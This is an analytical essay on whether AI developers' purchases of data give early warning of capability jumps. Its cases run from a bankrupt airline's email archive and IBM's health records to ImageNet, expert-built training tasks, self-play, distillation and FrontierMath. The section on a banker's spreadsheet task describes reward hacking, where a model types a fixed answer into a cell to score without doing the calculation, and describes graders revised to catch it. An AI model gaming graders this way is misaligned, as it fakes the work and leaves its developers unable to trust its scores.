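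Most office work is harder to score than a login page, because no program can check whether a reply to an angry supplier was tactful or a budget proposal was wise. Developers have to pay people to write marking criteria or have another model judge the result, and both methods introduce errors. The recorded decisions are not always good ones either, especially when they come from a struggling company, such as an airline that went bankrupt twice in two years. Employees also settle many things in person or by telephone, so the written record may omit important steps.

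### A market in workplace records

Spirit's sale was unusually large, but smaller companies had been selling the same kind of material for months. Much of this trade goes through firms that help start-ups close down. When the captioning company cielo24 shut, one such firm, SimpleClosure, helped it sell 13 years of chats, tickets and emails, according to a Forbes article quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Gizmodo reported prices of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for such archives.

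According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), SimpleClosure began offering data sales in April 2026, had handled more than 150 by October and expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year. One founder received about $25,000 for a failed cryptocurrency company's code and expected another $15,000 for its chats and documents. 科创板日报 reports that Protege, a much larger company that prepares business data for sale, had handled at least $100 million of transactions in 2026 by August, compared with about $30 million in the same period a year earlier.

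Brokers also approach companies that are still operating. In June 2026 the software company HubSpot announced that it would buy Warmly, a start-up that makes AI agents. Eight days later Mercor offered Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code records, files and meeting transcripts. Warmly's chief executive refused this and several similar offers. An intermediary in the Spirit sale told ITPro that it licenses "operational data" from leading companies to AI laboratories, and that the Spirit sale applied the same process to a bankruptcy. If so, the Spirit sale may be a small, visible part of a trade conducted mostly under private contracts.

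The growth of this market is fairly good evidence about which domain developers are targeting. Several evidently want agents that can do office work, and they are paying for suitable material. In *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, Stenlund (2026) attributes the demand to the development of assistants that work on their own. But developers have repeatedly announced this aim, so a forecaster could have learned it from their press releases without tracking sales. The market is much worse evidence about which developer will succeed, because a broker can sell the same archive to several laboratories and the public may never learn which ones bought it.

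Size is again a poor guide to value. Nick Heiner leads work on practice tasks at Surge AI, which buys workplace data for this purpose. He said that one company's chat history could be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined, if the conversations were varied and deep. Nobody has published a test of such claims. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* notes that no company has released a comparison between training on real workplace data and training on the alternatives. One alternative, a mock company staffed by paid experts, might work as well. Without a public comparison, high prices show only that buyers expect a benefit.

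Lawmakers may soon restrict the trade. No American federal law bans employers from selling workers' messages, according to the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Representative Mary Fosse of Washington state is sponsoring a Worker Data Privacy Act, which would prohibit such sales even after a contractor had removed the personal details. The bill addresses a real grievance, since Spirit's employees never agreed to sell their correspondence, but it could also make developers' data collection harder to monitor. If similar laws ended sales in bankruptcy courts, developers could still record their own staff, hire people to act out office work or buy archives abroad, all of which would be less visible to outsiders than court sales. Meta has already tried collecting this kind of material from its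 own employees, though it paused the programme after they revolted.

### The Spirit purchase as a forecast

Google has not yet released a model that could depend on Spirit's records, so an observer can write down a prediction now and check it later. The prediction should cover work that matches the archive, ideally finding information scattered across emails, chats, tickets and files, or repairing a large company's internal software. Customer service is a poor candidate because the sale left out customer calls and chats, so a better score on a test in which agents rebook passengers would be weak evidence that the records helped.

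Mercor's APEX benchmarks, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as scoring models on realistic workflows, are a possible test. Mercor, which bid against Google for the archive, sells training data to developers, so its tests may resemble material that some of them have bought. An observer should add an independent office benchmark and, for comparison, a mathematics benchmark. If Gemini improves just as much in mathematics as in office work, the airline's emails are probably not the reason.

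If removing personal details and reviewing the result take three months from the court's approval, and building tasks, training and testing take another three, the first model to benefit would appear in mid-May 2027. An observer could count releases from then until 31 December 2027, which would give between 9 and 16 months of warning from the auction on 14 August 2026. As a threshold, the observer could require Gemini to be at least six months ahead of the trend line through Google's own office-task scores from January to November 2026.

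| Result on office tasks | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Gemini passes the threshold in the window and no rival does | Evidence for the forecast |
| Gemini and its rivals pass it together | Inconclusive, since all may have new methods or similar data |
| Gemini passes it before mid-May 2027 | Evidence against, because the data probably came too late |
| Gemini stays near its trend until the end of 2027 | False alarm |

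The comparison with rivals matters because jumps also happen without special data. Suppose that one major release in four would pass the threshold anyway, and that each developer makes two such releases in the window. Google's chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.75², or 44 per cent, so a success would be barely surprising. If three rivals had the same chance and their results were independent, the probability that only Google succeeded would be 0.44 × 0.56³, or about 8 per cent, so that result would be much more informative. The one-in-four rate is invented, and an observer would have to estimate the real one from past releases.

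Google might also have bought the archive mainly for airline software. The Next Web notes that two days before the auction, Google Cloud signed a five-year partnership with Ryanair on fleet operations and maintenance scheduling. A good tool for reassigning crews after a storm could justify $10 million without making Gemini better at ordinary office work. The forecast above would then be a false alarm, even though the purchase was worthwhile. Google could settle the question by publishing results for two otherwise identical models, one trained with Spirit's records and one without, but it has given no sign that it will.

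### IBM's patients

IBM once spent far more on private records. In 2015 it was promoting Watson, which had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a future assistant for doctors. That April it bought Explorys and Phytel, two companies that handled patient data, and in August it agreed to buy Merge Healthcare, which managed medical images, for $1 billion. In February 2016 it announced the purchase of Truven Health Analytics, which had large collections of insurance claims and other health data, for $2.6 billion. IBM said the combined collection would cover about 300 million patients.

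A forecaster looking at IBM in 2016 had all the evidence that the Spirit sale provides, and more. IBM was rich and experienced, the domain was clear, and the company openly intended to use the data for AI. Merge and Truven alone cost 360 times as much as Spirit's archive. Yet no one has traced a jump in IBM's medical AI capability to these records. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the health-data business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, for a price that the press put at a little over $1 billion.

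The records were poorly suited to the most ambitious promises. An insurance claim shows what a doctor billed for, but often not why the doctor chose a treatment or whether the patient recovered. Different hospitals also recorded the same facts in different ways. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that IBM had trained Watson for Oncology, which was meant to recommend cancer treatments, on a small number of hypothetical patients devised by doctors at a New York cancer hospital, rather than mainly on such records. STAT also reported that internal documents described some of the product's recommendations as unsafe. An observer would therefore have been wrong to assume that this well-known product relied on the expensive data.

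The price was also misleading, because IBM had bought working businesses with software, staff and paying customers. Truven sold analysis to insurers and employers, and some of the $2.6 billion paid for that income. In December 2022, researchers at Google reported that their general language model had scored 67.6 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, over 17 points above the previous best. This was a clear jump in medical AI, though not the advance IBM had promised, since exam questions are easier to score than the care of real patients. A list of companies buying patient records would have pointed to the wrong developer.

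### Microsoft, GitHub and Copilot

Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, looks like the opposite case. Microsoft announced the $7.5 billion deal, to be paid in shares, in June 2018. In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggests lines of code and whole functions as a programmer types. Anyone who predicted in 2018 that Microsoft would use GitHub to automate programming would have been right three years in advance.

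Copilot used a version of Codex, a model that OpenAI had built by training a descendant of GPT-3 on code. OpenAI tested Codex on 164 short programming problems, and the largest version solved 28.8 per cent at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. The purchase counts as a hit by the definitions used for the other cases.

OpenAI trained Codex on public code that it had collected from 54 million GitHub projects in May 2020. Nobody needed to own GitHub to get such code. Google had offered a searchable copy of millions of GitHub projects since 2016. In July 2019, almost two years before Copilot, a Canadian student named Jacob Jackson released a code-completion tool based on GPT-2 and trained on about two million files from GitHub. DeepMind, which belongs to Microsoft's competitor Google, downloaded 715 gigabytes of GitHub code to train AlphaCode. When DeepMind presented AlphaCode in February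 2022, it performed about as well as the median entrant in programming contests.

Owning GitHub probably helped Microsoft in other ways. The company could offer Copilot to tens of millions of programmers who already used GitHub, then learn from which suggestions they accepted. These advantages help a product spread and improve faster after release, but they do not explain how Codex learned to program. In 2018, Microsoft had given other reasons for the purchase, mainly winning over software developers and bringing them to its cloud services.

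Microsoft's developer conference in May 2020 was a better guide to the timing of the advance than the purchase of GitHub. At the conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demonstrated a model trained on GitHub code that wrote short Python functions from English descriptions. The demonstration gave the public 13 months' warning of Copilot, a third of the notice that the purchase had offered, but it also provided evidence that the method worked.

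## Data made to order: labels, expert work and training environments

A company that pays people to create data has to tell them what to create, so an outsider who sees the instructions learns which ability the company wants and how to test for it. Existing data is a less specific clue, since Microsoft could have used GitHub's code for many purposes and Google has several possible uses for an airline's email. The volumes of made-to-order data are usually tiny, because developers use most of it in post-training.

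### ImageNet and its paid voters

In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Princeton began building ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the objects they show. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". According to *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), they entered each category's names into several image search engines in five languages and collected more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category. Only about one search result in ten showed the right object, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, voted on whether each picture contained it.

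Harder categories needed more votes. At least ten workers judged a first sample of pictures in each category, and the team used their answers to estimate how reliable a vote was. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97 per cent likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83 per cent likely that it showed a Burmese cat. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7 per cent of the accepted pictures were correct.

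The team presented 3.2 million images in June 2009. From 2010 it ran a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses at the object in a new photograph, and an error meant that all five were wrong. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, trace the results of entrants who used only the supplied images:

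| Year | Winner's error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed image features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Deep neural networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep neural network |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet. It cut the error rate by 9.4 points, compared with 2.4 points the year before, a large enough drop to count as a capability jump under any sensible threshold.

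Workers had started labelling in July 2008, a little over four years earlier. The public release gave more than three years' warning. An observer could have identified the domain in 2009 and the test from 2010, but not the date or the winner. The Toronto team had not collected the images, so someone tracking who paid for the labels would have been watching other universities.

### How much of the jump came from the images

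All the entrants in 2012 had access to the same images, so the images cannot explain why Toronto beat the others. The official results (ImageNet, 2012) list the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, with an error of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Extra images also made little difference to Toronto's result. A version of its system that also learned from a larger ImageNet release had an error of 15.3 per cent, only 1.1 points lower than the version without those images.

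AlexNet did need a large collection, though. For *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained a close copy of it on reduced versions of the ImageNet contest data. Its first guess was right 55.2 per cent of the time with up to 1,300 images per category, 47.6 per cent with 500 and 38.4 per cent with 250. With 100 images, training failed and the network did no better than chance, although other settings might have worked. PASCAL VOC, the leading contest before ImageNet, had fewer than 20,000 images in 2010, so a network of this size would probably have struggled there.

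The basic network design was much older than the images. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a similar, far smaller network to read handwritten digits in 1989. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy more than halved that network's error by updating it with modern techniques, without adding data or compute. The Toronto team used several such techniques, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it memorises less. They trained for about a week on two graphics processors, where ordinary processors would probably have needed months.

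Because the images, the chips and the design worked only in combination, I doubt anyone can assign a meaningful percentage of the 2012 jump to each. As with protein structures, the best clue to timing was an early success of the method. In August 2011, about 14 months before AlexNet's result, a Swiss team's neural network, trained on graphics processors, beat people at recognising traffic signs.

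Researchers can more easily separate the causes of later progress. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the results of well-known image classifiers. They then calculated the contributions of algorithms, compute and data by changing one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the results. They attribute 65 per cent of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50 (2015) to algorithms and 35 per cent to compute. Data contributed nothing because both networks learned from the same images. For two later Google models trained on about 300 million images, data's share was about 12 per cent.

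ImageNet's organisers also compared the effects of extra labels and better methods more directly. In 2014 they enlarged the training set for a harder task, finding every object in a picture. Retraining an unchanged University of Amsterdam system on the larger set raised its score from 22.6 to 26.3 points. The Amsterdam team's improved system scored 32.0, and that year's winner scored 43.9. Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that the additional labels helped but that better methods produced most of the year's gain.

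### From a banker's spreadsheet to a reward

Developers now pay experts to define a piece of professional work and specify what counts as doing it well, whereas Mechanical Turk workers only had to say what was in a picture. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI, divide the product into tasks and training environments. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, usually a program or another model that scores the result. A training environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts, such as a copy of Excel, and can support hundreds of tasks.

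Suppose a developer hires a former investment banker to write a task about a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. In the task, investors buy a company for $500 million, using $200 million of their own money and $300 million of debt. Five years later they sell it for $800 million, with $180 million of debt left to repay. The model has to build a spreadsheet that calculates the investors' annual return.

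The banker first solves the problem and finds that the investors keep $620 million, which is 3.1 times what they put in, or a return of 25.4 per cent a year. The banker then writes the grading rules. The model earns 0.5 if the spreadsheet calculates the return correctly, 0.3 if the company's accounts balance in every year, and 0.2 if the layout follows industry conventions. To test the calculation, the grader changes the sale price to $900 million and checks that the return rises to 29.2 per cent, because otherwise a model could earn the 0.5 by typing "25.4%" into a cell.

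Engineers load the task into the copy of Excel, and the model tries it repeatedly. Four attempts might score as follows:

| Attempt | Return | Accounts | Layout | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Types in the answer as a fixed number | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Forgets the remaining debt, untidy | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
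| Wrong return, accounts do not balance | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

One common method adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. After training on many such tasks, the model should also build better spreadsheets for companies not included in those tasks. Engineers test this on tasks they kept out of training.

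The method fails if every attempt earns the same reward, because there is nothing to compare. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model could solve at least occasionally, such as once in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task when the success rate reached about 70 per cent. Their greatest concern was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the work, as with the typed-in number above. Experts and engineers may have to revise a grader many times before it catches such tricks.

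A working grader measures progress from the first day of training. A developer can also turn old workplace records into similar tasks, but commissioned tasks show intentions more clearly because the developer chose the subject before the data existed.

### Prices and suppliers

Most of the interviewees who discussed prices with Barber and Denain said a task costs $200 to $2,000. The banker above would cost $1,500 for ten hours at $150 an hour. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat service Slack.

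The compute used to train on a task can cost more than the expert work that goes into it. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task. Its paper *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that this cost rises as tasks get longer. A typical attempt at a current training task produces about 100,000 tokens, five times as many as on SWE-bench Verified. At $15 per million tokens, one attempt costs $1.50, and a model makes many attempts. Mechanize concludes that saving money on the task itself is a mistake, but it sells tasks and so has a financial interest in that conclusion.

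The main suppliers are private companies that do not publish full accounts, so the figures for the whole market are rough:

- Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Bloomberg reported only about $870 million for the same year.
- Surge AI's revenue had passed $1 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI, which was not working from audited accounts.
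- Mercor announced in October 2025 that it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year.
- Specialist environment makers often sign contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026. Expert data is therefore expensive but still a small part of total spending, so an observer tracking budgets could easily overlook it.

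Recruitment is probably easier to follow than revenue. Suppliers advertise for doctors, lawyers or engineers, and an unusual number of advertisements for one profession could indicate a model's target domain months before its release. As with workplace archives, the advertisements would rarely reveal the buyer. Two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to tasks cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Developers are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

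### OpenAI's bankers

On 21 October 2025, *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) described leaked documents about a secret OpenAI project called Mercury, which collected work from former investment bankers. More than 100 of them were earning $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel for deals such as stock market listings and restructurings. Each was expected to submit one model a week. A reviewer sent back corrections, down to margin widths and italics for percentages, before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

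A hundred financial models a week is very little data, but a forecaster could have predicted from it that OpenAI's next AI models would improve at the spreadsheet work of junior bankers. OpenAI has an internal test of this work, with tasks such as building a buyout model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, The Decoder lists GPT-5's score, and OpenAI published GPT-5.4's score when it released that model.

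| Model | Release | Average score | Warning time from the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 43.7% | None |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 59.1% | 22 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 68.4% | 51 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 87.3% | 135 days |

The lag is unknown because nobody has published the project's start date. If GPT-5.4 depended on the bankers' work, the lag was at least 135 days, since the project was already running when Bloomberg reported it. For GPT-5.2, the minimum would be 51 days.

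The prediction was right about the domain. OpenAI said that it had put a particular focus on spreadsheets, presentations and documents with GPT-5.4. It is less clear whether progress sped up sharply. Scores rose by about 5 points a month up to GPT-5.1, 10 up to GPT-5.2 and 7 up to GPT-5.4, which is not a clear jump. However, points are harder to gain near the top of a scale. The models closed about 9, 23 and 28 per cent of the remaining gap to 100 per cent each month, so by that measure the pace roughly tripled. A forecaster who had not chosen a measure in advance could argue either that there was a jump or that there wasn't.

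The evidence that the bankers caused the improvement is even weaker. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the banking score rose by 9.3 points. OpenAI's score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, rose by the same amount, and the former bankers presumably did not contribute to that gain. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2, which may account for some of the rise between those two models.

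Another problem is that the bankers may have helped write the test. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company uses experts "to improve and evaluate" its models. If the same people, or people following the same instructions, wrote both the training tasks and the test, a model could score well by learning their layout habits and still produce work that falls short of what a bank needs. Outsiders can't check, because the test is private. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 led OpenAI's models on Finance Agent, a test by the outside company Vals AI. The two results do not conflict, because Finance Agent measures research in company filings more than spreadsheet building. But Anthropic's result counts against a forecast that Mercury would give OpenAI a general lead in finance.

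I would count Mercury as a correct early warning about the domain, but leave open what caused the capability gain. The information came from a leak, though, and a monitoring system cannot depend on leaks.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta spent far more in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI. Reports of the talks appeared in the week before the deal. Meta had released its disappointing Llama 4 models two months earlier, so a forecaster might reasonably have expected better training data to bring better models.

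On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new research group. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 52 on its general index, compared with 18 for Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick and slightly higher scores for the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If we date the acquisition from the June deal, the lag and the warning time were both about ten months. This was a jump for Meta, but it was catching up with abilities that its rivals already had.

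Meta's investment in Scale bought much more than data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with several colleagues to lead the new group, which then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other companies at very high salaries. Meta said it had rebuilt its pretraining, including the model's design and the selection of data, and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Any of these changes could explain much of the improvement.

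Some signs also suggest that Scale's data was not Meta's main reason for the deal. Meta was already a customer. In August 2025 TechCrunch reported that the new group was also buying data from Surge and Mercor, and that some of its researchers considered Scale's work inferior. The purchase also led Google and OpenAI to move work from Scale to their other suppliers, although it had looked like a gain in data for Meta.

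The deal did not indicate a domain either, since Scale had prepared data for everything from self-driving cars to chatbots. A much smaller commission, for health data, would have been more informative. When Meta announced Muse Spark, it said it had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on training data for health questions, and in its published results the model beat its main rivals on a difficult health test. Someone who had learned about the physicians in 2025 could have predicted that strength, but outsiders who first learned of them from the announcement had no warning.

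### Hours of robot practice

Robotics depends heavily on commissioned data, because the web has very little information about the forces and movements needed for tasks such as folding a shirt. Developers pay people to steer robots by remote control, or to do chores while wearing cameras and sensors, and often report dataset size in hours.

In October 2023 Google DeepMind and academic partners released Open X-Embodiment, which pooled more than a million recorded robot movements from 22 types of robot. At laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 per cent more often on average than the laboratories' existing methods.

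However, the number of hours is a poor guide to how much performance will improve. In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar places improved fairly predictably with the number of different places and objects in the training data, but further demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people collected enough varied data for a robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time at two simple tasks in new surroundings.

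In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI, working at a much larger scale, reported that its models' error in predicting the next movement fell along a smooth curve as the amount of data grew. It had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 a week. This error is the robotic counterpart of a language model's loss, and it doesn't show which chores a robot will be able to finish. An observer would therefore learn more from how many different homes and workplaces a company is recording in, and what people are doing there, than from its total hours.

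## Advances that no data purchase announced

A program that has the rules of a board game can generate its own experience by playing, and developers now use related methods in mathematics and programming. With these methods, a system can improve a great deal while its developer acquires little or nothing that outsiders would notice. Robot developers pay for recordings of tasks such as folding a shirt because nobody can write down the rules for doing them.

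### Self-play in Go and chess

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its developers had trained it to predict the moves in about 160,000 games between strong human players on an internet server, then had it play against itself. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

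That December Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Their program, AlphaZero, has a neural network that looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and how the game will end. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, guided by these estimates. The simulations usually find better moves than the network would choose unaided. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

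l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's forecast of it. π is the share of simulations that tried each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move. The last term keeps the parameters small. As the network improves, it guides the simulations better, and they give it better moves to imitate.

The rules of a game can replace an archive of past games as a source of positions and results, because they determine which positions can arise and who has won. DeepMind used computing power to generate AlphaZero's training games, with 5,000 of Google's own chips playing the games and 64 more training the network. In chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million games in nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), or roughly 1,400 a second.

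| Game | Training time to overtake an earlier champion program | Match of 100 games after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

Chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match, whose results DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

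An observer who tracked purchases of game records in 2017 would have missed AlphaZero. The useful clue was the AlphaGo Zero paper, which came out seven weeks earlier. The advance was also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Few jobs outside games have rules that determine whether the work succeeded.

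### Practice with checkable answers

Mathematics problems with known answers come close, because a program can check the final number without following the reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this to train R1-Zero, which it presented in January 2025. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The model also earned a reward for setting out its answer in the required format. DeepSeek then compared each reward with the average, as in the banker's spreadsheet example, and also divided by the spread of the rewards:

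A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. The correct ones score +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. If only one is correct, it scores +3.9, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, or 5.3 million answers, without showing the model any worked solutions at this stage.

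The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek's first version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0 per cent, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) also reports. The score reached 86.7 per cent when the model answered each question several times and DeepSeek counted the most common answer. DeepSeek fine-tuned another version on a few thousand human-style examples, mainly to make its reasoning easier to read, and its score was only 59.0 per cent until further training raised it. Other developers adopted similar methods, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that such reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

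R1-Zero still depended on a great deal of data. DeepSeek had pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. Without that pretraining, the model would have got nearly every question wrong, leaving no successes to reinforce.

The practice questions were a tiny addition. DeepSeek lists 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 8,000 software repairs, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The mathematics questions average 122 tokens each, or 3.2 million in total, about as much text as 14 volumes from Harvard's library. Outsiders had little chance of noticing them. In April 2025, three months after the release, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) still described the training questions as coming from unknown sources. DeepSeek later published the counts, but they conflict with its report that training made 1.6 passes over the questions.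 That figure implies about 208,000 questions, more than twice the 88,000 listed.

R1-Zero therefore counts as a miss for data signals. As in the earlier cases, a demonstration of the method was the better clue. OpenAI had released o1-preview four months earlier and said it had trained the model to reason using reinforcement learning.

### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also train one model on the output of another. In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes answers to many questions, engineers discard the bad ones, and a weaker model (the student) learns to predict the rest. DeepSeek made about 800,000 examples, most of them with R1's help, and trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, compared with 63.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek also trained that student's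 base model by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and it scored only 47.0 per cent.

Through distillation, a developer can train a student model on the answers of a strong teacher model instead of an archive. This works because the teacher has already learned from the books, licences and expert work that its own developer paid for. The teacher can also produce a worked answer on any topic the student's developer chooses, so the developer is not limited to what people happened to write. No books change hands, and no outsider will notice except the teacher's owner, who may see an unusual number of requests. Some distillation happens by accident. DeepSeek reports that it did not deliberately train its base model on synthetic data, but that it found many answers written by OpenAI's models on the web pages it had crawled.

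Models can also produce the tests used to check answers. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two contest websites that keep their test cases private, and had an older model write programs to generate new tests. Engineers then ran solutions known to be correct to weed out faulty tests, and kept the tests that exposed mistakes in solutions known to be wrong.

Distillation explains how followers catch up better than how leaders advance, since a student model seldom surpasses its teacher on the material it copies. But leading developers do use their older models to help train new ones. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and from specialised models that fill gaps where suitable training data is scarce. Astra was also the first model whose training OpenAI had other models play a significant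 role in supervising, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI has not published how much the synthetic data or the supervision by other models contributed.

### The rise on FrontierMath

Mathematics is a good test of whether data purchases give early warning of advances, because progress was fast and Epoch AI measured it. Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level problems that can take a specialist days. Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) gives the best score in July 2025 as 6.3 per cent, while other accounts go as low as about 5 per cent, a difference of less than one problem. Most leading models scored zero.

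| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The last row comes from a different version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, two of which are public, and removed 7. If the errors made those 19 problems impossible to answer correctly, GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved about 60 per cent of the problems without errors in March. The real rise since then was smaller than the table shows.

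It was probably still a jump. The ratio of right to wrong answers grew by about 30 per cent a month from July 2025 to March 2026, then doubled every month until September. Without the 19 faulty problems, the ratio grew by about 40 per cent a month in the first period and about 60 per cent in the second. Astra got only one of the remaining problems wrong, and a second mistake would have cut the 60 per cent figure to about 40.

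OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and holds many of its problems and solutions, so it could in principle have trained on them, but the results do not suggest that it did. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI holds and 55 per cent of those Epoch keeps from it, though the difference could be due to chance. Astra missed only one problem in all, so it missed at most one of those kept from OpenAI.

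Repeated attempts by the older models would probably not have been enough. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 tried problems 32 times and solved only one that no other run had solved. Organising the attempts better may do more. AgentWiki's *Frontier Math*, which relays newsletter reports, gives 48 per cent on Tier 4 for a DeepMind system of cooperating agents, against 19 per cent for the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own. A developer can make such a change without new training data.

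### Looking for a signal

The clearest public sign that a developer was acquiring advanced mathematics is the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and later ordered harder ones. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before announcing its o3 model in December 2024. An observer who treated this disclosure as a signal would have had 20 months' warning of Astra.

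OpenAI ordered 300 problems for a test, which is few even by the standards of R1-Zero. The order also didn't show which developer would advance. Anthropic had no access to OpenAI's problems, but its Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8 per cent on Tier 4, compared with 83.0 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

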